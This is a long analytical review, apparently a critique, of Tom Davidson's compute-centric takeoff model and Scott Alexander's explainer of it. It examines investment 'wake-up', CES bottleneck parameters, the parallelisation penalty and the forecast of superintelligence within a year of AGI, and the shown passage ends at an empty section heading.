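Users of the model choose the compute requirement for AGI and the gap, and a formula in the code calculates how much compute each smaller share of tasks needs. The trade-off relies on the formula's assumption that these requirements, including those for shares below 20 percent, are spaced in fixed proportion to the gap. The table applies the formula to Davidson's best guess and to a case in which AGI is a thousand times harder to train but the first 20 percent of tasks are no harder than before.

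| Share of tasks | Best guess (gap of 4) | Harder AGI (gap of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁹ FLOP |
| 50 percent | about 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 20 percent | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10 percent | about 1.4 × 10³¹ | about 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5 percent | about 4 × 10³⁰ | about 3 × 10²⁹ |

In the harder case, automating 5 percent of tasks takes less than a tenth as much compute as before. Wake-up, when investors get excited about AI, happens at 6 percent, so the model forecasts it about two and a half years earlier. Learning only that the hardest tasks are harder than expected gives no reason to think investors will get excited sooner.

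A critic traced this result to the code and rewrote the formula so that the gap no longer affects tasks below 20 percent. Wake-up then stayed where it was, and takeoff in the harder case lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Commenting before the critique was published, Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above 20 percent, they are probably more bunched together below it too. That assumption is a reasonable default, but it doesn't help someone whose new evidence concerns only the hardest tasks.

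In the long document, Davidson calls the method "pretty hacky" and says small variations in it don't affect the results much. The formula also conflicts with his own expectations. He thinks going from automating about 1 percent of tasks to 20 percent will take at least roughly as many orders of magnitude of additional compute as going from 20 percent to 100, but in the formula everything below 20 percent spans only half as many as the range above it.

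The critic also doubts that a slower takeoff would bring AGI forward outside the model, though it does so in the model if only the gap changes. Whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate may also limit how much AI can speed up research before it can do them. When the critic widened the gap to 7, strengthened those bottlenecks and stopped the model from using extra running time to make up for smaller training runs, takeoff slowed and AGI came later. Davidson's two-for-three exchange therefore holds only if the cause of a slower takeoff changes nothing else in the model.

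## How rising investment speeds the model up

With the gap set at about four orders of magnitude, the length of takeoff depends on how fast the largest training run grows. Davidson gets that speed from the three growth rates introduced earlier, written here as g:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent on the run)

The rates add up exactly because they are continuous, like interest that compounds at every instant. A continuous rate of 40 percent means a rise of 49 percent over a year, and a rate of 230 percent means a tenfold rise. Dividing the sum of the rates by 230 percent therefore gives orders of magnitude per year. *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending grows at 30 percent and the other two factors at 40 percent each. These total 110 percent, or about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of six orders of magnitude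 would take 13 years.

Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast has the same three terms, each growing about 28 percent a year. Once spending on a single training run reaches 1 percent of US GDP, its growth slows to 3 percent a year. At those rates, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 11 years, or 15 if spending growth has already slowed. Davidson expected investment to grow much faster once people saw how much AI could earn.

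### Wake-up

He thought AI that falls short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. When he wrote, the market for AI chips was probably about $20 billion a year, and the whole semiconductor industry spent about $70 billion on research. He expected governments, militaries and large technology companies to increase spending as fast as they could once they noticed the difference.

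The model places this moment, called wake-up, at the point when AI can do 6 percent of cognitive tasks, or about $3 trillion of work a year. The growth rates of spending switch to higher values at wake-up, so spending climbs more steeply from then on rather than jumping immediately.

| | Growth rate before wake-up | Growth rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware research | about 4 percent | 17 percent |
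| Spending on software research | about 20 percent | 25 percent |
| World spending on AI chips | about 20 percent | 22 percent |
| Largest run's share of the world's chips | about 55 percent until 2030, then none | about 75 percent, up to a limit |

The "before" figures in the last two rows follow from *Takeoff speeds report*, where Davidson expects chip spending to grow about fivefold by 2030 and spending on the largest training run to grow about 400-fold. On these numbers, the main immediate effect of wake-up is on how many chips go into one training run. It hardly changes how fast the world buys chips.

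### Wars and chip factories

Davidson assumed that after wake-up, buyers would take every chip the industry could make, so he looked for cases that show how fast production can grow when demand doesn't limit it.

| Precedent | Growth rate | Davidson's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor industry revenue | 6 percent (2012–20), 18 percent (2018–20) | demand would be much higher after wake-up |
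| Revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker | 14 percent (2011–21), 29 percent (2019–21) | one company can hire its rivals' experts |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20 to 45 percent | chips have a far more complicated supply chain |
| Building chip factories | 14 to 35 percent | assumes the number of factories doubles in the time it takes to build one |

Davidson gave the first row the least weight. From the other three he took ranges centred on 22.5, 25 and 17.5 percent, and the model uses their average, 22 percent. He would be surprised by anything below 10 percent or above 40. *Takeoff speeds report* calls all the investment figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

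The 17 percent for hardware research has similar origins. US federal spending on defence research grew 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and spending on space research grew 36 percent a year from 1954 to 1966, though from almost nothing. Research spending at the chip designer Nvidia grew 19 percent a year from 2016 to 2021.

Judging by past data on graphics chips, FLOP per dollar doubles about five times each time the total ever spent on hardware research doubles. If that total grew at 17 percent, FLOP per dollar would grow at 88 percent and double about every nine months. But faster spending raises the total's growth rate slowly, because after a long period of 5 percent growth in annual spending, the total is about twenty times the annual amount. On Davidson's figures, the total's growth rate passes 10 percent only after about eight years, so much of the extra hardware research comes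 too late to affect a short takeoff. He suspected that this was too pessimistic, because spending might more than double at once, but he wasn't sure that the industry could use so much new money productively.

Each doubling of total research spending on software brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so 25 percent growth in spending gives 31 percent growth in software efficiency. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test had halved every 16 months, which implies returns twice as high. Davidson followed Cotra in halving them to be cautious, because researchers get quick feedback on an established test and would get much less on a system that nobody has built before. With the higher figure, AGI would arrive about three years sooner.

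### Eight years without help from AI

The share of the world's chips that a company can use limits the size of its training runs. An estimate that Davidson commissioned put the world's stock of discrete graphics processors at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year if every chip ran non-stop. He thought a single run could use at most a tenth of that, for example by taking 30 percent of the chips for four months. Such a run would still be several hundred times as large as PaLM's, or several thousand times as large under broader counts of the world's chips. He expected companies to use up much of this room by 2030, leaving a possible further increase of one or two orders of magnitude.

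Davidson's simplified calculation of takeoff assumes that the share rises tenfold, which takes about three years at 75 percent growth, and then stops rising. The other sources of growth (more chips, better chips and better software) together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year throughout.

| Period | From the rising share | From everything else | Speed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
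| First 3 years | 0.33 a year | 0.4 a year | about 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Next 4.5 years | none | 0.4 a year | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 3.0 | about 0.5 on average | 4.0 |

The total is seven and a half years, which Davidson rounds to eight. More than half of the distance goes by in the first three years, because reallocating chips that already exist is quicker than designing and making new ones. (The June page describes the share as tripling each year, but gives a growth rate of 72 percent, which is a doubling. Only the doubling fits the initial speed of 0.7.)

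A narrow gap therefore shortens takeoff more than proportionally. A gap of two takes less than three years to cross, since the whole crossing happens during the fast period. *Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case in which one company buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a system with a hundred times as much compute as any before it. Davidson points out that companies could rule this out by enlarging their training runs early, while AI is still weak, which would leave no room for a sudden increase later. He doesn't recommend doing so, because larger runs might also bring wake-up forward by many years and leave less time for safety work.

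The simple sum gives a takeoff of eight years, three fewer than Cotra's fastest growth rates give. But when Davidson ran the Full Takeoff Model with people doing all the research, takeoff in the best-guess scenario lasted about 12 years. The full model includes bottlenecks that the simple sum leaves out, such as the time it takes for each year's new chips to add up to a large stock. Including AI's own contribution to research shortened takeoff to 5 years. Investment also has only a modest effect on the date of AGI. Davidson attributes about two years of the difference from Bio Anchors to faster growth in spending on training runs, and about six to the help of AI systems that fall short of AGI.

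### Demos, 2034 and one order of magnitude a year

In the Astral Codex Ten explainer, the process starts when AI looks exciting in "rigged demos" and investors pour in money. "Rigged" is Alexander's joke, and it makes the boom sound like a response to hype. *Takeoff speeds report* has "impressive demos", which Davidson expects to show that AI really could automate large amounts of work. He also mentions another source of investment, in which AI companies reinvest what they earn from their products. In the model, the boom begins only when AI can do $3 trillion worth of work a year.

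Alexander writes that Davidson guesses wake-up will happen around 2034. Davidson guesses the 6 percent threshold, and the simulation calculates when AI will reach it, though his numbers do imply a date near 2034. With his best-guess inputs, automating 6 percent of tasks takes roughly 5 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP. He estimated that a billion-dollar training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹, and the largest run roughly doubles each year from then until wake-up. It would reach the threshold around 2035, or around 2033 if the 2030 run cost four billion dollars.

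By June 2023, Alexander thought the date was "way too conservative" and wondered whether wake-up had already happened. He decided that it probably hadn't fully happened, because one of Davidson's analogies was a wartime footing and the world didn't seem that obsessed with AI funding. But the munitions figures are meant to show how quickly factories can expand, not what the public mood would be at wake-up. The model's test for wake-up is whether AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, and Davidson's guess of 10 percent for GPT-4 suggested that wake-up might be close.

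The 2034 date could be too late for two reasons. Investors may get excited before AI can do 6 percent of tasks, in which case only the threshold needs lowering. Or AI may reach 6 percent with much less compute than Davidson assumed, which would also cast doubt on his estimates for later milestones, including AGI. Alexander could mean either, and a reader who wants to correct the forecast in the playground needs to know which.

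Alexander's growth figure is harder to reconcile with the report. He says the largest training run, at about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, will grow "by about an OOM [order of magnitude] per year for a while". At that rate it would pass 10³⁵ FLOP, the explainer's figure for human-level AI, in 2033, a decade before the date he gives as the model's forecast. For his figures to agree, growth that fast must be brief. Davidson's projection for 2030 implies growth of 0.6 or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and his rates for human investment after wake-up start at 0.7 and fall.

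One order of magnitude a year does match the recent past. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* break down the growth of the previous decade, using Epoch's data, and set it beside a forecast for takeoff:

| Orders of magnitude a year | Previous decade | During takeoff, with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
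| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | about 1 | about 1.3 |

Spending grows more slowly during takeoff than in the decade before, despite wake-up, because company budgets and the world's supply of chips limit it. The explainer attributes most of the early growth to excited investors and only "a little" to software and hardware. In the slides, money accounts for half of the past growth and slightly more than half of the growth in Davidson's projection to 2030.

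### Why there is only one wake-up

Alexander says the model uses a single wake-up for convenience, and that the real wake-up is gradual and had already begun. He is right, and Davidson would probably agree. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical summary on the model's website, includes a chart of possible wake-up dates, but those dates vary because the model was run many times with different inputs, and within each run everybody still wakes up at once.

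Davidson lists as a limitation that the model doesn't represent anyone's incentives to invest, and relies instead on "hacky assumptions" about spending before and after wake-up. In the model, hardware research grows at 17 percent a year whether or not the last training run made money. Spending does respond to the size of the economy, so if GDP growth rises from 3 to 7 percent, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster. But investors never lose confidence, so they would keep investing even if AI reached 6 percent of tasks and then disappointed its customers for five years.

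The missing incentives could also make the model too slow. *Takeoff speeds report* says that a company about to spend $1 trillion on computing power could afford to pay $500 billion, about seven times the semiconductor industry's annual research budget, for research that doubled what each dollar bought. Firms that reasoned this way would try to raise their spending all at once, which steady 17 percent growth doesn't allow. It isn't clear which error is larger. Alexander's objection to the switch happening at a single moment doesn't settle this, because a model with a gradual switch could still have investors who ignore profit.

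If companies instead start enlarging their training runs gradually, well before AI can do 20 percent of tasks, AGI should arrive sooner, but they will have used up some of the easy growth before takeoff begins. This happens to some extent in the model, where investors wake up when AI can do 6 percent of tasks. If the largest run had already reached its maximum share of the world's chips by the 20 percent mark, the simple calculation would give a takeoff of ten years instead of seven and a half.

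## How AI speeds up AI research, and what holds it back

AI's help with research cuts Davidson's best-guess takeoff from about 12 years to about 5. *Takeoff speeds report* describes two feedback loops behind the difference. Better algorithms make the largest training run more powerful, so AI learns to do more research tasks. They also let the same chips run more copies of the AI, so more work gets done on the tasks it has already learned. Both loops add to the research effort, which produces better algorithms. Better chips start the same loops, but more slowly, because factories have to make them first, while a new algorithm can run on chips already in use.

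How much AI speeds up AI research depends on the work AI can't do. A laboratory with a million AI programmers but only one person who can approve experiments may hardly move faster. Economists have a standard formula for such situations, called the CES production function. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the simulation is three of these functions, one each for the general economy, hardware research and software research.

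### The CES function

CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note in which Davidson returned to the subject, gives the version with two inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Usually, Y is a country's output, K is its capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and L is its labour. For AI research, Davidson uses Y for the pace of software progress, K for computing power and L for thinking, whether by people or AIs. The weight α is roughly K's share of the work. ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other, and it can't be higher than 1.

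- At ρ = 1, the formula becomes αK + (1 − α)L. The inputs simply add up, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of machines.
- As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. Extra labour always helps, but less and less. If α is a half, four times the labour gives twice the output.
- When ρ is very negative, the scarcer input decides everything, as with left and right shoes.

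Any ρ below 0 puts a ceiling on output. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, leaving only the term with K, so output can't rise above α^(1/ρ) × K. In the table, K stays at 1 and α at a half, so that output starts at 1, and labour then increases.

| ρ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | unlimited |
| 0 | 10 | unlimited |
| −0.2 | 6 | 32 |
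| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | just under 2 | 2 |
| extremely negative | 1 | 1 |

Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), instead of ρ. The two are related by σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of 0 corresponds to a σ of 1. A σ of 0 means that neither input can replace the other.

### What automating half the tasks is worth

Davidson applies the function to a long list of tasks. Suppose AI takes over a share x of them. The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, as in the earlier example of the hundred workers, so output grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). The largest gain comes when AI does an unlimited amount of everything it can do, so that only the human tasks hold output back:

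smallest gain = 1/(1 − x)

largest gain = 1/(1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75 percent | 4 times | 64 times |

With 50 percent of tasks automated, moving people to the remaining tasks doubles output, and unlimited AI can then multiply the result by up to four. Most of the gain comes from automating the later tasks. Automating the first fifth can almost double the pace of research, while going from half to three quarters raises the maximum eightfold. The maximum also depends heavily on ρ. With half the tasks automated, it is 4 at a ρ of −1 and 64 at −0.2.

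These multipliers apply on top of growing investment. If laboratories double their human effort while AI doubles what that effort achieves, research inputs quadruple. But the boost to annual progress is temporary, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

*Takeoff speeds report* estimates when AI starts to contribute more to research than growing human investment does. It uses the simpler case of ρ = 0 and assumes that effective compute grows at 100 percent a year. AI's contribution to the growth of software research is then 100 percent a year multiplied by the share of tasks it has automated. Human investment grows at 25 percent a year, so AI overtakes it once it has automated a quarter of the tasks. The threshold for hardware research is about the same. The threshold for spending on chips is about 45 percent, because AI raises that spending only by making the whole economy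 bigger. Davidson thought that bottlenecks would raise the software threshold to perhaps 35 percent.

Even so, AI's help may already be the main factor in AI progress when takeoff begins. The model assumes that AI research is a little easier to automate than other work, so by the time AI can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it might do 40 percent of those in AI research.

### Equipment, experiments and crowded laboratories

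Some limits remain even after AI can do all the thinking. Hardware researchers need equipment to test materials and new chip designs. The model assigns 30 percent of the tasks in hardware research to capital, and neither people nor AIs can take them over. Data on research spending in general put labour's share at 65 to 90 percent. For the economy as a whole, the model assigns half of the tasks to capital.

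Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about 100 times but raise GDP only about sixfold. He reasoned that billions of very fast, brilliant minds could greatly speed up research but do much less to supply people with goods and services using existing technology. In the CES formula, these limits correspond to a substitution parameter, ρ, of about −0.26 for hardware research and −0.39 for GDP, so the −0.5 quoted in the explainer is only one of several ρ values in the model.

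In software research, computing power for experiments takes the place of equipment. Researchers have to train AI systems to find out whether their ideas work. Davidson's model measures this input in physical compute, so it grows when the world gets more or better chips, but not when algorithms improve.

The parallelisation penalty, λ (lambda), represents the effort wasted when many people work at once. Doubling a laboratory's researchers multiplies its useful research by 2^λ. Davidson's best guess is that λ is roughly two thirds, so doubling the staff gives about 1.6 times the research. The name "penalty" is confusing because a lower λ means more waste, and a λ of 1 would mean none.

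Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so a thousand of them do only 1,000^(2/3), or 100, times as much useful work as one. A single researcher thinking a thousand times as fast would avoid this duplication and do 1,000 times as much. Davidson therefore gives fast-thinking AIs a tenfold advantage over the same amount of human labour, an advantage that would be larger if parallel researchers duplicated more work. He multiplies the tenfold figure by three because AIs need no sleep or leisure and by two because they are better motivated, which makes an AGI 60 times as productive in research as a person.

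### A takeoff about two and a half times shorter

Davidson couldn't work out the combined effect of these factors on paper, so he and Epoch ran the simulation with and without AI's contribution. The table gives times in years for the general economy and uses Davidson's scenario names.

| Scenario | With AI's help | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Short, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
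| Long, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

Overall, he estimates that AI's help shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The five ratios average about 3, and the same comparison for research tasks averages about 2, so 2.5 is a fair middle value for a wide spread. (The June page gives 12 years where this table has 14, which makes the best-guess ratio 2.4.) The effect is weakest with the conservative inputs, where takeoff lasts 27 years even with AI's help.

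Alexander writes that around 2040 research will speed up "VERY VERY FAST", with more progress in two years than in decades of business as usual. But readers can't tell from the explainer how much of the short takeoff comes from AI's help and how much from money.

### Starships and stealth bombers

Alexander introduces bottlenecks with an imaginary argument about a superintelligent AI that can design a starship in seconds. Skeptics compare this to taking the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even with everyone helping, the Romans would need centuries to build up coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchip industries before starting on the plane. Believers reply that the AI could design robots to build the factories. The skeptics ask who will build the robots, and the believers suggest retooled machinery, micro-organisms or nanomachines. Alexander concludes that the argument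 can't end, because it depends on what something much smarter than us could think of.

The Roman example is a good, accessible account of why people disagree, but it works less well as an introduction to ρ. The Romans' main problem is that they have to do things in order, such as getting steel before they build a refinery, and every stage takes time. The CES function calculates output from the amount of each input at one moment, so it has no stages or waiting. Davidson's model handles delay separately, through the slow build-up of the world's stock of chips and an optional lag between designing a chip and making it.

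Alexander describes two views of how much AI programmers would speed up AI research. Believers think that 100 million of them will do 100 million times the work of one person, which is what the formula gives at ρ = 1 if software needs nothing else. Skeptics think that the first few thousand will do everything useful and the rest will sit idle until the next training run finishes, which requires a very negative ρ. Davidson uses ρ = −0.5, which is closer to the skeptics' view. At that value, 100 million AIs can't make research more than eight times as fast as long as people still have to do half the tasks.

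Alexander also says that ρ covers two kinds of task that AI can't do, those that need slow humans and those that need physical machinery. AI gradually learns the human tasks, and none are left by the time AGI arrives. The need for equipment and experiments remains after AGI and limits how quickly AI can keep improving.

Scott Alexander admires Davidson for turning an endless argument into a number that fits a standard model. The number makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose its value. According to the explainer, the value is −0.5 in the economic contexts most similar to this one, but Davidson calls the evidence "weakly-relevant".

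### What a value near zero means

The explainer describes ρ twice, and the two descriptions conflict. In the first, 0 means no bottlenecks, positive numbers mean labour and capital can replace each other, and negative numbers mean a shortage of one holds back the other. This mostly matches the formula. At ρ = 0 output has no ceiling, but a scarce input still matters, since a hundred times the labour gave only ten times the output in the table above. The inputs replace each other perfectly only at ρ = 1.

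Later, Alexander tries Epoch's playground and says that setting a field called "labor substitution R&D" close to zero is one way to remove the intelligence explosion. He thinks the field is ρ and says that a number close to zero means bottlenecks "completely dominate". Under the formula, these two claims contradict each other. If the field is ρ, raising it from −0.5 towards zero weakens the bottlenecks. With half the tasks automated, the largest possible gain would rise from 8 times to 64 times at −0.2 and to about 2,000 times at −0.1. He would have to make ρ more negative to stop the explosion.

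If the field is the elasticity σ, Alexander's only mistake is calling it ρ. He is right about what it does, because a σ near zero means that nothing can replace anything else. The field's name fits either number. Epoch AI describes the playground as a place to enter the model's own parameters, which suggests that the field is ρ. But Alexander reports that the explosion disappeared near zero, as it would if the field were σ. So it isn't certain which part of the second description is mistaken. Either way, readers who remember both descriptions will think that a ρ of zero both removes bottlenecks and makes them absolute.

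### Would realistic values stop the explosion?

After trying different values for this field and the parallelisation penalty, Alexander had the impression that preventing an intelligence explosion takes values that don't match real economies. He cautions that 100 million disembodied workers would be an unusual situation and might face unusually severe bottlenecks.

The historical record that Davidson uses can't determine the size of the parallelisation penalty, λ. When research grows steadily, the record can be used to estimate only the product of λ and the returns to each doubling of useful research. For graphics chips the product is about 5.2, which fits a λ of 1 with returns of 5.2, or a λ of 0.1 with returns of 52. Both pairs predict the same progress while growth stays steady, but if research effort suddenly rose a thousandfold, progress would at first be 1,000 times as fast with a λ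 of 1 and only twice as fast with a λ of 0.1. A λ near zero may well be unrealistic, but showing that would take evidence from sudden expansions of research. A playground user commenting on *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds* found that changing λ from 0.7 to 0.1 altered the results considerably, especially with the conservative settings.

How much ρ limits software progress depends on whether the supply of chips is growing. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. If laboratories had a fixed amount of computing power and unlimited AI researchers, those values would limit software progress to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Researchers at Epoch had already argued that computing power would limit progress in this way, using the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate for American manufacturing, a σ of 0.7 (a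 ρ of about −0.4). They concluded that an explosion driven by software alone would end before algorithms became ten times as efficient. In Davidson's reconstruction, their argument implies that software progress could reach at most about six times its present speed.

So if software is improving on a fixed stock of chips, a lasting explosion requires unusual economic values. Alexander's claim fits the playground better, because there the chips and budgets keep growing, and a ρ of −0.5 still allows a lot of acceleration. But he also noticed that the "conservative" preset removes the explosion even after he puts both of his chosen parameters back to normal. Davidson considered each conservative value plausible on its own, though he didn't expect them all to hold at once. Evidently, enough cautious values together can stop the explosion without any of them being absurd.

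### Can researchers replace computing power?

Davidson argues in a 2025 note that estimates from factories exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research. The estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

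Estimates of ρ are closer to 0 over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually redesign production around whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast AIs could redesign it in days or weeks. He also expects them to find ways around expensive experiments, for instance by learning more from small ones or stopping unpromising ones early.

Davidson gives a good deal of weight to how low the ceilings are. Considering what researchers could do with unlimited thinking, he finds a maximum below ten times today's speed implausible, and even 30 times seems rather low to him. His reasons together lead him to put ρ for compute and thinking between −0.2 and 0. The argument from ceilings partly infers ρ from a guess about the maximum speed, so it can't persuade anyone who doesn't share the guess. Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low maximum.

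He adds that the exact value hardly matters early on, but the formula already gives sizeably different results for a thousand times as much thinking on the same chips. Progress becomes about 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0. With 100,000 times as much thinking, it becomes about 20 and 316 times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can replace researchers, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee; otherwise, the ratio should have changed little.

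In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, σ is 2.58, equivalent to a ρ of about 0.6, so compute and researchers can easily replace each other. Their other model counts experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs instead of raw compute. These experiments have become more expensive because the biggest runs have grown. In this model, the estimate of σ is −0.10. σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that researchers can't replace these experiments at all. In that case, a software explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

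The disagreement therefore depends on whether progress requires experiments near the largest scale. If small experiments are enough, better algorithms ease the shortage, since doubling their efficiency allows twice as many experiments on the same chips. They don't ease a shortage of near-frontier experiments, because the largest run becomes more powerful by the same factor. Davidson had already pointed out that the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier, and that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed as a result. This is strong evidence against the most pessimistic estimate.

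The data behind that estimate are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024, and assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes in advance the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the inputs they wanted to study. They warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The basic model has better data, but its result changed completely when they added the size of training runs, which shouldn't have happened if the model were correct. Neither number is a sound replacement for Davidson's guess.

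*GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation from Epoch AI, leaves open how strongly AI and human inputs depend on each other and lets users choose. Its documentation describes a central loop that resembles Davidson's, in which investment pays for more computing power, which trains and runs more capable AI. GATE also includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand computing power or other capital quickly, while Davidson's model relies more on growth rates that he chose by hand.

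*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that can do more research tasks from AI that does the same tasks with less compute, much like the two loops in Davidson's model. It treats research tasks as hard to substitute for one another and includes a parallelisation penalty, but leaves out bottlenecks from experiments and training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes those bottlenecks, along with shortages of human labour and of compute for running AI. It cites Whitfill and Wu on the possibility that experiments will be the bottleneck.

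## From human-level AI to superintelligence within a year

Davidson's takeoff ends when AI can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Alexander adds that AI will be "significantly superhuman" within a year after that. The reasoning is that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained the first AGI could put a huge number of copies to work on improving AI software.

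### A hundred million AI researchers

The Astral Codex Ten explainer quotes a sample problem about how quickly those copies could double the efficiency of AI software. The answer depends on how much research a doubling takes and how many AIs are doing it.

Suppose 20,000 good researchers now double software efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, people will have used up the easier ideas, so suppose a doubling is then 100 times harder and takes 4 million researcher-years.

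Suppose also that training AGI takes 10³² FLOP over four months, which is about 10⁷ seconds, and that the company then uses a tenth of this computing power to run AGIs that need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each:

10³² FLOP ÷ 10⁷ seconds = 10²⁵ FLOP per second

one tenth of 10²⁵ = 10²⁴ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10⁸, or 100 million AGIs

If each AGI does as much research in a day as a person, 100 million of them do 4 million researcher-years of work in about 15 days. The quoted answer is about a month, twice as long, perhaps because of cautious rounding. This difference matters less than the guess that research will be 100 times harder. If it is 1,000 times harder, the doubling takes five months.

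The calculation also assumes that 100 million researchers never get in each other's way. Alexander questions this by asking whether nine women can produce a baby in one month. Davidson's parallelisation penalty makes the estimated time much longer. A team of 20,000 would need 200 years for the harder doubling. With the penalty, a workforce 5,000 times as large would be only 5,000^(2/3), or about 290, times as fast, so it would need eight months.

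Fewer, faster AGIs would waste less effort. If the same chips ran 100,000 AGIs at a thousand times human speed, the doubling would take 25 days. In a footnote, Alexander calls the speed of the copies a "key issue", but he doesn't explain that it could determine whether the doubling takes weeks or most of a year.

The example is cautious about the number of AGI copies. Davidson's best guess is that training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP, and he calculates that computing power on that scale could run about 10 trillion copies.

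### The case for less than a year

Doubling software efficiency would still leave AI far short of superintelligence, which Davidson defines as AI that very significantly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He expects the first doubling to take a month or less, because software efficiency was already doubling about once a year and AGIs would increase the thinking that goes into software research more than tenfold. He thinks it more likely than not that the software feedback loop would keep accelerating progress after that without new chips. Davidson calls this a software-only singularity and expects it to continue until AI's total cognitive output has grown by several orders of magnitude.

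The supply of chips would probably be growing quickly too. Years before AGI, AI should be able to do much of the chip design, and it could help factories produce more chips.

The annual doubling is a faster starting rate than Davidson used to forecast AGI, where he cautiously assumed that software for training AGI doubles in efficiency only every two and a half years. If AGI made software progress exactly ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, an annual doubling would become a gain of about 1,000 times within a year. Starting from the slower rate, software would become only 16 times as efficient, so superintelligence within a year would depend much more on the singularity.

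Davidson says none of this is guaranteed. Software research may have become much harder by the time AGI arrives. Progress may have to wait for expensive experiments or for training runs that take months. If AGI takes less than about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, there may also be too few copies to speed up research much. In the sample problem, a training run of that size would leave enough computing power for 10,000 AGIs, half the number of human researchers. Physical experiments could slow hardware progress, and AGI might arrive before weaker AI has affected chipmaking much. Davidson thinks superintelligence could still follow within a year despite the software barriers, but he doesn't estimate how much time each barrier would add.

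The simulation is less useful for this period than for the years before AGI. Alexander asked Davidson why its curves level off at the end. Davidson answered that progress approaches physical limits, and that the model leaves out robots building more robots and chips because he mostly wanted to model the development of AGI and its immediate aftermath.

### What readers of the explainer were told

Davidson's draft estimated that going from AGI to superintelligence would take 1 to 12 months, which became "less than a year" on the June page. He introduces the forecast by saying that this question "has not been my main focus", and Alexander includes that sentence when he quotes the draft's estimate. Alexander comments only that the forecast is an obvious implication of the model and adds, "He who has ears to hear, let him listen."

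The passage Alexander quotes comes from Davidson's short summary, but the reasons for doubt are much further down the page. Several of them appear elsewhere in the explainer. The sample problem allows for research getting harder, and Alexander's skeptics imagine AI programmers sitting idle until a long training run finishes. But he treats these as general questions about how AI speeds up research and doesn't return to them when he gives the one-year forecast. He leaves out the possibility that there would be too few copies of the AI. He mentions the software-only singularity once, as an extreme case in which AI finds ways around everything that requires training or new chips, so readers don't learn that Davidson considered it more likely than not.

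When Alexander later repeats the forecast, he qualifies it only with a footnote saying that people might choose to slow down. He accurately conveys what Davidson expected, since Davidson expected it despite the barriers, but he gives readers little help in deciding whether to believe it.

### The side result becomes the main question

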